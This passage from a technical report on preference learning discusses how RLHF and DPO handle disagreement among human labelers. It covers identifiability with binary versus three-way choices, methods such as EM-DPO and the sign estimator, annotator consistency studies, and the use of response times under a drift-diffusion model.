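| The same, with preferences three times as strong | 50% | 18% |

In the last town, half the votes favour medium over short and half favour medium over long, but these votes come mostly from different people, so few people prefer medium to both. Pooled pairs don't show this, but a choice among all three does, because anyone who picks medium prefers it to both short and long.

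The positive theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from Fox and colleagues, says that one choice per person identifies the whole distribution of theta under four conditions:

- Each choice is among at least three responses. The person need only name a favourite.
- The features of the responses vary freely around zero.
- A person's theta is independent of the prompts and responses that person sees.
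- Extreme values of theta are rare enough for the distribution's moments (the averages of its powers) to determine it. A bell curve qualifies.

The independence condition fails on a site such as Arena, where people write their own prompts. The theorem also assumes that rewards are linear in known features, and it doesn't establish how many people are needed.

The abstract claims that binary comparisons are insufficient whenever each user gives a finite amount of data, but the proof covers only one label per user. Two binary labels per person are in fact enough if the other three conditions hold. This follows from a short derivation made here. Let g be a person's reward gap for some feature difference, and scale that difference by a small number s. The average label is E[tanh(sg/2)], whose expansion in powers of s contains only odd powers of g, so single labels reveal only the odd moments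 of g. If the same person labels a second comparison with the difference scaled by t, the average product of the two labels is

E[tanh(sg/2) tanh(tg/2)] = (st/4) E[g²] + higher terms,

and the full expansion contains every even power of g. Together, the averages determine all the moments of g. This works for every feature difference, so they determine the distribution of theta. A third response is therefore one way of linking judgements, and recording who gave which label is another.

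### Searching for types of user

Chidambaram and colleagues also propose a method, EM-DPO, that sorts people into a chosen number of types without being told who belongs to which. It starts with one copy of the language model per type and repeats two steps:

1. For each person, calculate the probability of belonging to each type from how well that type's model predicts the person's choices.
2. Retrain each type's model on everyone's labels, weighted by those probabilities, and update the estimated size of each type.

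They tested it on simulated people who chose phrases that suited their personality. Two of the three personalities were exact opposites, and each person made one choice. The table shows how often the trained models predicted choices correctly.

| Method | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
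| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option improved accuracy for the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but it stayed far below what was possible when types were known. A choice among three phrases contains more information than a choice between two, so some of the improvement might have come from that alone.

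Identification is less of an obstacle with 32 binary labels per person. On simulated survey respondents from four countries, EM-DPO was 2.9 points more accurate than a single model for Britain and 1.3 points more accurate for Pakistan, but 1.7 points less accurate for Indonesia and 0.7 points less accurate for Mexico. These figures slightly favour EM-DPO because they use its best model for each country.

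### Two labels from the same person

Shirali and colleagues propose a smaller change for developers who want only a default. DPO in effect assumes that the pooled share equals sigma(average gap). A better approximation adds a term for disagreement:

pooled share ≈ sigma(m) + (1/2) sigma''(m) × V,

where m is the average gap, V is the variance of the gap across people, and sigma'' is the second derivative of sigma. They call the result first-order corrected DPO.

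Anonymous labels can't be used to estimate V. Shirali and colleagues prove this for M-estimators, the broad class of methods that minimise a sum of losses over the data. V can be estimated if the same person labels the same comparison twice, because when each person chooses consistently but the total vote is close, people must disagree with each other. The rate at which a person repeats a choice therefore gives an estimate of V.

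In the summary example, the average gap between medium and short is -0.33 and V is 3.56. Under DPO's assumption, the medium summary would get 41.7% of the votes. The corrected formula gives 48.9%, and the true share is 50.3%. The correction removes most of the error, but a model fitted with it would still put medium slightly ahead of short. In a simulation with 40 responses and three types of user, the correction moved the trained model's preference from a compromise in the middle to the two regions with the highest average reward.

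The correction can't help with the mirror-image towns because V is the same in both. In each town, a person who votes twice on that comparison repeats their choice 73% of the time. The two-label derivation avoids this problem only because it uses many small differences between responses.

### Counting only unanimous votes

If a developer can get a label from every type of user on every comparison, the average becomes exactly learnable. The method keeps only the comparisons on which all types agree. With K equally common types, the odds that a unanimous vote favours the second response are the product of the types' separate odds. Multiplying odds adds up reward gaps, so

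P(second response, given agreement) = sigma(K × average gap).

In the comparison between medium and short, all three types agree on medium 2.5% of the time and on short 6.9% of the time. Medium therefore wins 27% of unanimous votes, which is sigma(-1) = sigma(3 × (-0.33)), so the method recovers the correct average gap of -0.33. But it discards the 91% of comparisons on which the types disagree. With ten types that are all close to indifferent, only about 1 vote in 500 would be unanimous.

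Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for direct methods, which train the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. Their theorem requires more than three types and covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the model's probabilities. Many combinations of gaps have the same average but produce split votes at very different rates. A loss that leads to the right average must reach its minimum at that average for all of these combinations. This is possible only if split votes add a constant to the loss, and a constant has no effect on training.

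A developer can use all the labels by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this takes more computation and requires knowing each labeler's type. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that a developer who can weight each person's labels differently on each comparison can make standard RLHF recover any weighted average of users' parameters. In the first town, the developer would have to give the strong minority's labels 69% of the weight instead of 31.7%. Calculating that figure requires already knowing how strongly each group feels.

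In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and three simulated annotator types that preferred different response lengths, the unanimous-vote method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. For models trained with DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The comparison does not adjust for the number of labels each method used. For each pair of responses, Shirali and colleagues asked all three types repeatedly until they agreed, while the standard method used one label per pair.

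Other kinds of feedback can replace some of this information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) assumes that the reward of each response follows a bell curve and adds two questions about whether the reward exceeds fixed thresholds. If 84% of answers put a response's reward above 0 and 50% put it above 1, the reward's mean and standard deviation must both be 1. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* estimates the average from anonymous choices and the time each one took.

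### Assuming that tastes are symmetric

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues works without information about who gave which label. It estimates the direction of the average theta, which is enough to rank responses by average reward. Instead of using extra data, it assumes that people's tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, as in a bell curve. This means that for every group whose theta differs from the average by some amount, an equally large group differs by the same amount in the opposite direction.

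Under symmetry, the majority on every comparison favours the response with the higher average reward. Standard training can still get the direction of the average parameters wrong, because it fits the size of each majority, and people with strong preferences have too little effect on that size. Suppose the features are independent and Gaussian with variance 1, and two equally common types have the parameters (6, 1) and (-4, 1). The average is (1, 1), which weights both features equally, but standard training gives the first feature only about a seventh of the weight of the second.

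The sign estimator instead picks the theta that predicts the most labels correctly, regardless of confidence. A theta does this when it agrees with the majority on every comparison, as the average theta does. In the example, the estimator recovers the direction (1, 1). If feature differences also vary continuously around zero, no other direction predicts as many labels correctly.

This precision requires many labels. The estimation error shrinks like n^(-1/3) for n labels, so halving it takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for most estimators. Training on the exact error count is also computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation that they make steeper during training.

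Without symmetry, the sign estimator can pick the wrong response. Suppose the gap between two responses is 6 for 25% of a town and -1 for the rest. The average gap is 0.75, which favors the first response, but 55% of the votes go to the second.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs. The personas' tastes did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. Compared with standard training, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average theta from 63 to 41 degrees, and reduced disagreement with the true average about which response was better from 12% to 8%.

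An error of 41 degrees is still large. It would produce 23% disagreement (41/180) if the feature differences pointed equally in all directions. The actual figure was much lower, presumably because real responses differ mostly along directions that both standard training and the sign estimator learn well. The sign estimator also beat a method that sorted users into types, although that method used data on which labels came from the same user. Sorting users into two types improved on standard training, but three or five types did worse than two. Each simulated user was drawn at random from the 200 personas and gave only five labels, which is little evidence about that user's type.

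## What disagreement between labels means

When a group splits evenly between two responses, the vote count doesn't show why. People may want different things, and each would give the same answer if asked again. They may instead all find the choice close, and answer differently the next time. Or many may have had no preference and picked a response because the form had no option to say so.

The developer should respond differently to each explanation. If people stably differ, any single default will disappoint half of them, so the developer should personalise. If each person's answer is random, there are no individual tastes to learn, and the developer should average over more labels to see whether either response has a small advantage. If people have no preference, more labels of the same kind will only add random answers, so the developer should ask in another way, for example with a clearer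 prompt or a "no preference" button.

### What an even split leaves open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much binary labels leave undetermined about a single question. In their model, a person's response is +1 for the second option, -1 for the first, or 0 for anything else, such as a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare the two. If the labeling form allows only two answers, a person whose response is 0 picks one at random with equal probability. The model doesn't assume a reward function or the Bradley-Terry formula.

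Let m be one person's average response to the question. Three quantities describe the population:

- **Average direction, D**, is the average of m across people.
- **Persistent disagreement, tau**, is the variance of m across people.
- **Non-binary mass, alpha**, is the share of responses that are 0.

The second option's share of the binary labels is (1 + D)/2, so the labels determine D. They leave the other two quantities almost free. Someone whose response is 0 with probability a can't have an m larger than 1 - a in size, and m² is never larger than the size of m. Averaging these facts over people gives the limits

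alpha ≤ 1 - |D| and tau ≤ 1 - alpha - D².

Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination of tau and alpha from zero up to these limits is compatible with the same binary labels. For each combination, they construct a population by mixing two extreme populations. In one, everyone is identical, so tau is zero. The other contains only people who always pick the first option, always pick the second, or never have a preference.

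For an even split, D is 0 and the limits reduce to tau + alpha ≤ 1. The allowed values of tau and alpha form a triangle, and the three explanations correspond to its corners.

| Population | tau | alpha | Gives the same answer twice | Chooses "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Half always pick the first, half the second | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
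| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

The town of Ruths and Omars lies between the first two rows. Ruths' average response is 0.46 and Omars' is -0.46, so tau is 0.21. A clear majority doesn't determine tau or alpha either. If 70% of labels favour one response, tau can be as high as 0.84, or alpha as high as 0.6.

### Repeated questions and a third button

Suppose the same person answers the question twice, and the two answers are independent apart from coming from the same person. The expected product of the two labels is then m², which averages D² + tau across people. Therefore

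tau = average of (z_1 × z_2) - (average of z)²,

which is the covariance between a person's two answers. Put another way, two different people disagree more often than one person disagrees with themselves, and the difference is exactly tau/2.

The share of people who press a "no preference" button directly measures alpha. A developer needs both this data and repeated answers because, in the table, repeated answers look the same in the first and third rows, and button responses look the same in the first and second.

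Suppose 60% of labels favour the second response, so D = 0.2. When people answer twice, their two answers match 70% of the time. The average product of the two answers is therefore 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4, and tau = 0.4 - 0.2² = 0.36. As a check, two different people disagree 48% of the time, and one person's two answers differ 30% of the time. The difference, 0.18, is half of tau. In a separate group with a third button, 25% press it, so alpha = 0.25.

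Saravanan and colleagues turn these estimates into a rule. If alpha is above a cutoff, the developer should ask again. If it isn't, the developer should personalise when tau is above its own cutoff and average out the noise otherwise. With the cutoffs of 0.15 from their simulations, the developer in the example should ask again, even though the persistent disagreement is also large.

They also bound the data needed. Let G be the smallest distance between any of the estimated quantities and its cutoff. To make the right decision on all of Q questions with probability at least 1 - delta, it is enough to have, for each question,

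- (128/G²) × ln(6Q/delta) single labels,
- (32/G²) × ln(6Q/delta) pairs of repeated labels, and
- (2/G²) × ln(6Q/delta) answers with the third button.

For one question, with G at 0.1 as in the example and a 95% chance of success, the bound gives about 61,000 single labels, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 answers with the third button. The bound is very cautious because it covers every possible population. Under the usual normal approximation, a few hundred single labels and about 80 of each of the other kinds would put both estimates two standard errors from their cutoffs. Even these smaller numbers are far more than most preference datasets collect on one comparison.

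### Memory, habit and biased guesses

Saravanan and colleagues test the method only on simulated labels, which they generate from the same constructions they use in the proofs. The simulations confirm the algebra but can't show whether people behave as the model assumes.

The most doubtful assumption is that repeated answers are independent, since people may remember what they said. Suppose a person recalls the first answer and repeats it with probability r. The average product then rises from D² + tau to r + (1 - r)(D² + tau). If everyone in a town answers at random and r is 0.3, the estimate of tau is 0.3, and a developer who follows the rule will personalise for tastes that don't exist. A longer delay between answers makes people less likely to remember the first, but it also gives them time to change their minds, which lowers the estimate.

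Habits cause a similar problem. Someone who always picks the response on the left appears to have a stable preference if the order stays the same, and appears to answer at random if the order is shuffled each time.

Annotators may not remember their own choices well. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a 2026 study of choice blindness, researchers secretly swapped the annotator's chosen response for the other one in 200 trials with 50 annotators. Even participants who described the trick afterwards had missed most of their swaps. But some who noticed nothing gave reasons that fit their original choice, so they may have retained some memory of it.

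It is also generous to assume that people with no preference choose as if flipping a fair coin. Suppose 40% of people have no preference and pick the longer response 75% of the time, while everyone else splits evenly. The longer response gets 60% of the votes, although people with a preference don't favour it as a group. Saravanan and colleagues show that with a bias like this, binary labels no longer identify even D.

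If there is only one button for choosing neither response, labelers who think the two are equally good give the same answer as those who can't compare them. Separate buttons would distinguish the two groups. Asking labelers about the same pair twice would show whether the same people abstain each time.

### What more repeats reveal

Two answers per person to the same question are enough to estimate the average and variance of people's choice probabilities. The value of personalisation can depend on other features of the distribution of those probabilities. Further repeats help because k independent answers per person identify the distribution's first k moments, a standard result for mixtures of binomial distributions.

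Suppose each person picks the second response with their own probability p, and answers the same question k times independently. The chance that a randomly chosen person picks it j times is the average, across people, of

(k choose j) × p^j × (1 - p)^(k - j).

This expression, when multiplied out, contains no power of p above k. The answers therefore determine at most the first k moments of the distribution, which are the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^k. They determine all k of these, because the average of p^j is the chance that a person's first j answers all favour the second response. One label per person gives only the average of p, and the covariance formula is the case k = 2.

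Two answers per person are not enough to distinguish the next two towns. In the first town, half the people have p = 0.25 and half have p = 0.75. In the other, three quarters have p = 0.5, an eighth always pick the first response, and an eighth always pick the second.

| Town | Two answers match | Three answers match | Four answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a moderate preference | 62.5% | 43.75% | 32.0% |
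| A quarter have absolute preferences | 62.5% | 43.75% | 34.4% |

Both towns have an even split and tau = 0.25, but a system given each person's p would correctly predict 75% of choices in the first town and only 62.5% in the second. Telling the towns apart requires at least four answers per person, and it takes about 1,600 people for the difference to reach two standard errors.

### How often people repeat their answers

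The little evidence available suggests that people are only moderately consistent when they compare the same language-model responses twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance. Some of the mismatches were changes to "about the same" rather than reversals.

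A model can still learn a lot from labels with a repeat rate of 74%. If every mismatch is a reversal, a model that knew each person's usual choice would predict their labels correctly between 74% and 85% of the time. Its accuracy would be 74% if people are perfectly consistent on some comparisons and answer at random on the rest, and 85% if the inconsistency is spread evenly across comparisons.

In a larger study outside language models, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 scenarios, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the patients' characteristics to make the repeats harder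 to recognise.

People gave their own more common answer at least 99% of the time on the three uncontroversial scenarios and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Accidental answers explain little of this inconsistency, because people could go back from a confirmation screen and did so in fewer than 2% of trials.

In one of these scenarios, 53% of choices went to one patient. Two different people disagreed about half the time, and the same person changed their answer about a fifth of the time. A rough calculation from the reported averages puts tau at about 0.6, so most of the split was persistent disagreement, unless people remembered their earlier answers despite the precautions. Participants couldn't abstain, so alpha could be anything from 0 to 0.4.

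Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session's answers and found that models from different sessions made significantly different predictions. Some people may therefore have changed how they weighed the patients' characteristics, which is a different problem from random error around a fixed preference.

Stable aggregate preferences can hide the reasons labels disagree. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, reports a reliability of about 0.97 between aggregate preferences estimated from random halves of the data. This shows that the researchers measured D precisely, but all three explanations of an even split are consistent with reliability that high.

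### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in the responses themselves, using two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. Annotators favoured different responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

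The researchers developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 such pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then checked the list on 50 more pairs from each. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
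| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. This is plausible, but neither dataset can confirm it without repeated labels. A large difference in length gives annotators a reason to disagree, but it doesn't show that someone who preferred the shorter response would prefer it again. The strongest evidence for the conclusion comes from cases where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, which make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. But the repeated ChatGPT comparisons suggest that even strong preferences can be unstable.

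How a developer should respond also depends on the cause of the disagreement. A stable taste for short answers is a reason to personalise. If two annotators read an ambiguous prompt differently, asking the user what they meant would help more. Repeated labels wouldn't distinguish these cases if each annotator stuck to their own reading of the prompt, because tau includes any lasting difference between annotators.

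Reward models trained in the standard way favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models that predict a distribution of rewards, and these were better at recognising pairs of responses that divided annotators. Predicting that annotators will disagree is useful, but it doesn't explain why they disagree.

### Answers without a preference behind them

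In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether people always have a preference to report. They draw on research about non-attitudes, which are answers people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion. Converse (1964) found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their own earlier answers. Other research suggests that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind.

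Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts in *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which American annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They based this on a simulation that repeatedly drew panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

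But the test counts annotators as inconsistent if their ratings vary widely within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random sets of their own ratings. It doesn't measure whether they repeat their answers, so someone who considers some privacy questions harmless and others dangerous would score badly even if they gave the same ratings every day. The more consistent half also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, so filtering replaces a mixed panel with a stricter one. The result shows that the verdict depends on who is on the panel, which could reflect real differences in values. *PluriHarms* itself found that personalised models predicted ratings better than models of the consensus, as one would expect if the differences were at least partly stable.

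Ghafouri and colleagues found more direct evidence in PRISM, where they identified 44 cases in which the same person scored an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences, based largely on the content. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, these numbers don't show how common either is. Scores can also drift while choices stay the same, since a person who becomes more generous with points might still prefer the same response in a direct comparison.

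Wording also affected ratings. On three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator scored two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and 0. However, a single researcher judged the equivalence, and annotators on average rated one of the reactor prompts 15 points more harmful than the other, so they may have seen a real difference between the two.

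Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers repeat 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, at least 20 items apart. In their example, 500 repeats add 5% to the cost of a 10,000-item project. These repeats are too few to estimate tau for any one question, but they could give a useful average for the whole dataset. If the developer also got a label from another person on each of those 500 questions, they could estimate the average tau by doubling the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person changes their answer. The standard error would be about 0.06.

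### When context changes the answer

A person's answers may change between occasions and still express their values. One PRISM participant rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The reply could reasonably seem balanced on one day and evasive on another, and the participant may care about both fairness and directness. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who picks response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. The Bradley-Terry model can describe such a person because it requires only that the probability of picking A is stable.

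They make an exception for answers with no preference behind them and for answers that follow irrelevant features such as wording or order. Random answers from people with no preference don't reverse the majority, but they make preferences look weaker. If half the population has no preference and answers at random, and 80% of the rest favour a response, that response gets 65% of the votes. The fitted reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.62, so the model gives this question too little weight against others. A systematic effect of wording or order can make the wrong response win, and collecting more labels in the same way won't correct it.

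Context can also mislead a developer when every label is sincere. Suppose Ruth prefers the short response 90% of the time on her phone and 40% of the time at her desk. A system trained only on the labels she gives at her desk would send her long responses on her phone. If the system records whether she is on her phone or at her desk and treats that as part of the prompt, one reward function can describe both preferences, and her labels no longer look inconsistent.

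## Response time as a second signal

A preference label records which response a person chose, but not how long the choice took. Psychologists have found that people usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so response time could indicate the strength of a preference even when the person would almost always choose the same response. Sun and colleagues propose using response time to fix the failure they proved in Theorem 2. Other researchers use it to estimate average rewards from anonymous choices or to train reward models with less data.

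### Evidence that drifts towards a boundary

The usual theory of how long people take to choose is the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. A person starts with no evidence for either response. The evidence W then moves up and down at random, but on average it drifts towards the response the person values more. If W reaches an upper boundary at b, the person picks the second response. If it reaches a lower boundary at -b, they pick the first. In symbols,

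W(t) = v t + B(t),

where the drift v is the reward gap and B(t) is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose variance after time t is t. When the gap is large, the evidence moves quickly and reliably to the boundary for the better response. When the gap is small, the person takes longer and makes more mistakes.

The choice probabilities follow from the fact that the average of exp(-2vW) stays at its starting value of 1. Write p for the chance that the evidence ends at b. At the moment of decision,

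p exp(-2bv) + (1 - p) exp(2bv) = 1,

and solving for p gives sigma(2bv). Sun and colleagues set b = 1/2, so p = sigma(v). This is the Bradley-Terry model, so a developer who discards the times is left with ordinary Bradley-Terry labels.

The average time follows in a similar way. The average of W - vt stays at 0, so the average evidence at the moment of decision equals v times the average time. That average evidence is also b times the average label, which is tanh(bv). Therefore

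average time = b tanh(bv) / v,

or tanh(gap/2) / (2 gap) when b = 1/2. For a toss-up the average is 1/4. The units are arbitrary. If a person takes ten seconds on average over a toss-up, for example, one unit is 40 seconds.

At gaps of 6 and 8, the chances of picking the preferred response are almost the same, at 0.9975 and 0.9997, but the average response times are 0.083 and 0.062. A developer needs about 2,200 labels, but only about 21 response times, for the observed average at a gap of 6 to lie two standard errors from the value expected at a gap of 8.

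### How much the time adds

Times are most useful when preferences are strong. The probability of a choice z and a time t depends on the gap v only through exp(bvz - v²t/2). A derivation from this formula, made for this report, shows that the best estimate of the gap from n answers to one comparison is b times the sum of the labels divided by the sum of the times. Its standard error is about 1 / sqrt(n × average time).

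| Reward gap | Average time | Answers for a standard error of 0.5, labels only | The same, labels and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.231 | about 20 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 89 | 27 |
| 6 | 0.083 | about 1,600 | 48 |

Times add almost nothing when the choice is close, because the average time hardly changes as the gap moves away from zero.

Suppose Ines cares twice as much as Ruth, while Paul cares as much as Ruth but is more consistent because he waits for twice as much evidence. Response times can also distinguish Ines from Paul.

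| User | Drift towards the short response | Boundary b | Picks the short response | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Ines | 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.19 |
| Paul | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |

Paul takes four times as long as Ines, but we can use response times to infer who cares more only if we assume that everyone's evidence is equally noisy. If we double a person's drift, boundary and random movement together, the evidence reaches the boundary at the same moment, so their choices and response times stay the same.

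### A ratio that is linear in theta

Rearranging the formula for average time, with b = 1/2, gives the identity that Sun and colleagues use:

average label / average time = 2 × reward gap.

The average label follows a tanh curve, and the average response time contains the same tanh factor. Dividing the average label by the average response time cancels that factor and leaves a ratio that is linear in theta, so a linear estimator can use it.

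To get these averages, Sun and colleagues assume that K people with the same theta answer every question. For each question they divide the average label by the average time, and the reader uses this ratio where it previously used the label:

score = (1/N) × [sum over i of (average z_i / average t_i) d-phi_i^T U d-phi_q].

Training chooses the U that minimises the squared error in predicting the query's own ratio. As N and K grow, the average of the ratio times the feature difference approaches 2 Sigma theta, where Sigma = E[d-phi d-phi^T]. A reader with U = Sigma^(-1) then gives twice the true reward gap for any theta.

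Theorem 3 shows that training finds this reader. It assumes that the comparisons and the users' parameters vary in every direction, and that the feature differences and U are bounded. The loss then has a single lowest point, whose distance from Sigma^(-1) shrinks at least as fast as 1/sqrt(N) + 1/sqrt(K). Corollary 1 covers a new type of user with any theta, including one outside the training population. If K people of that type answer M questions, the mean squared error of the score is at most of order

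1/M + 1/N + 1/K + 1/sqrt(NK).

The reader works for new users because the best U depends only on the comparisons, whereas in the label-only version it also depended on how strongly the training users felt.

However, Theorem 3 doesn't show that response times are necessary, because repeated labels alone would be enough in the limit it describes. Its reader receives K labels and K times per comparison, while the label-only reader in Theorem 2 receives one label. As K grows, the average label approaches tanh(gap/2), so 2 artanh(average label) approaches the reward gap. The gap is also linear in theta, so a linear reader could use this estimate in the same way.

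Response times help when K is small. If the gap is 3 and ten people answer, there is a 62% chance that all ten agree, in which case the artanh formula gives an infinite estimate. The ratio stays finite because it also uses how quickly they answered.

But K can't be as small as 1. The average of z/t for a single answer is larger than the average label divided by the average time, because the average of 1/t is larger than 1 divided by the average of t. For a gap of 1, the average of z/t is 3.6 instead of 2, and for a gap of 6 it is 15.9 instead of 12. Its relationship to the gap is curved again, though much less than for labels, so no single U is right for everyone. A system that serves only Ruth would have to ask her each question many times, or find other people already known to share her theta.

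### Accuracy with and without times

In their simulation with two training clusters, Sun and colleagues also trained linear attention and the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with response times. The table gives accuracy in percent. New users come from a third cluster.

| Model | Familiar users, labels only | Familiar users, with times | New users, labels only | New users, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
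| Linear attention | 93.6 | 87.8 | 78.3 | 89.1 |
| GPT-2 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 69.4 | 87.5 |

Adding response times raised accuracy on new users by 10.8 points for linear attention and 18.1 for GPT-2, but lowered it on familiar users. Extra information can't make an ideal predictor worse, so the way the models were trained must have caused the drop. The models with response times were trained to predict a noisy ratio, while the theory's label-only predictor is trained to predict the label itself. This different target may also explain part of the gain on new users, since it could have made the models rely less on the two training clusters.

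The paper also doesn't report whether the label-only models received labels averaged over the same K simulated annotators. If they didn't, the models that used response times learned from K times as many answers. Without the per-user logistic regression baseline, we can't tell how accurate predictions based only on the new users' labels could have been.

The other experiment used real choices by 42 people, who each answered 60 to 200 questions. Each question offered two pairs of foods, and the participant received one food at random from the chosen pair. Sun and colleagues held out a small group of participants as a new type and trained GPT-2 on the rest.

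| Examples in the input | Familiar users, labels only | Familiar users, with times | New users, labels only | New users, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.6 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 60.5 |
| 8 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| 16 | 67.5 | 71.0 | 63.1 | 70.5 |

The gain for new users grew from 2.4 points with four examples to 7.4 with 16, as one would expect if the times carry information about each user. But the features were the participant's own ratings of the foods, along with their squares and products, so the model's inputs already included what each person liked to eat. It had to adapt only to how the group combined those ratings, such as how much its members disliked the risk of getting the worse food. Learning a new user's values from text would be much harder.

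### One choice and one time from each person

With response times, a developer can also estimate the average reward gap when each anonymous person answers only once, which isn't possible from labels alone. In the earlier town with an evenly split vote and a minority with a gap of 6, most people who vote for the second response feel strongly, so they take 0.14 units on average, while those who vote for the first take 0.23. The times are reversed in the mirror-image town, so a developer with both votes and times can tell the two towns apart.

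*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, by Echenique, Fallah, Huang and Jordan, turns this into an estimator. It multiplies each person's label by a weight that depends on their time, and takes the average:

estimated average gap = (1/n) × [sum over i of z_i w_b(t_i)].

In the drift-diffusion model, a person's choice and response time are independent once the preference gap v and the boundary b are fixed. The average label is tanh(bv), so multiplying each label by a weight based on response time gives an unbiased estimate of v if the average weight is v / tanh(bv). Echenique and colleagues prove that exactly one smooth weight function, w_b, has this property for every v. Each weighted answer is then an unbiased estimate of that person's gap, so the average of these answers is an unbiased estimate of the average gap for any mixture of people. This table gives the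 weights for b = 1/2, alongside half the single-answer ratio 1/t.

| Time taken | Weight w_b(t) | 1/(2t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 0.008 | 1 |

A choice that takes twice as long as the average toss-up counts for almost nothing.

With the same weights, the method of Sun and colleagues would no longer need K people. If the linear reader received z w_b(t) instead of the ratio of averages, its summary would approach Sigma theta with only one answer per question. Echenique and colleagues use nearly the same calculation to estimate the population's average theta, treating z w_b(t) as a noisy measurement of each person's reward gap and running ordinary linear regression on the feature differences.

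The weights depend on b, which a developer must also estimate. Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone shares one boundary and find it from the fastest answers. Let L(lambda) be the average of exp(-lambda t) over everyone's times. When lambda is large, only very fast answers contribute. The drift has had little time to act on these, so their frequency depends mainly on how far away the boundary is. The estimate is

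b ≈ [log L(lambda) - log L(4 lambda)] / sqrt(2 lambda),

with lambda growing slowly as more people answer. Comparing two values of lambda cancels the largest error that a single value would leave.

They prove that the estimates of the boundary and the average theta both converge to the true values. In one simulation, people's drifts are spread evenly between -0.25 and 0.75, so the average is 0.25. The estimate from a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to the labels would settle at about 0.22, however many people answered. The error of the estimator that uses response times kept shrinking up to the largest sample, a million people.

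They also tested the method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money now and $10 later. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person separately and used the average of the parameters as the target. They then hid who had made each choice and tried to recover the target's direction from samples of up to 5,000 choices. Cosine similarity to the target, which is 1 for a perfect match, reached about 0.998 with response times but levelled off between 0.993 and 0.994 with labels alone. Adding response times therefore reduced the angular error from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6.

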